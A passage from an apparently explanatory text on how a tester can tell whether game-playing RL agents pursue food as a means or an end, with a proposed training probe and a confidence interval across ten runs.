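B's pursuit of food doesn't weaken when the diamond is ticked, however. The control shows that B uses the list when deciding whether to make a sword, but it may never have learned that the list has any bearing on food. Or it may be pursuing a full food level for its own sake, which would also explain why it leaves the island cow alone when it is full. Both explanations predict the same meals in all six scenes. To separate them, the tester could train B further on episodes in which the list is nearly complete and the agent is hungry, but plants are the only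 food. If B then also stops crossing for cows, it has probably learned when food is useful. If it keeps crossing, either explanation could still be right.

The tester can use the other seven networks to judge how far these results extend beyond the individual agent. If six of the ten behave like A, the tester can report that this kind of training produced a routine in six runs out of ten. The 95 percent confidence interval for the share of further runs that produce a routine would be 26 to 88 percent.
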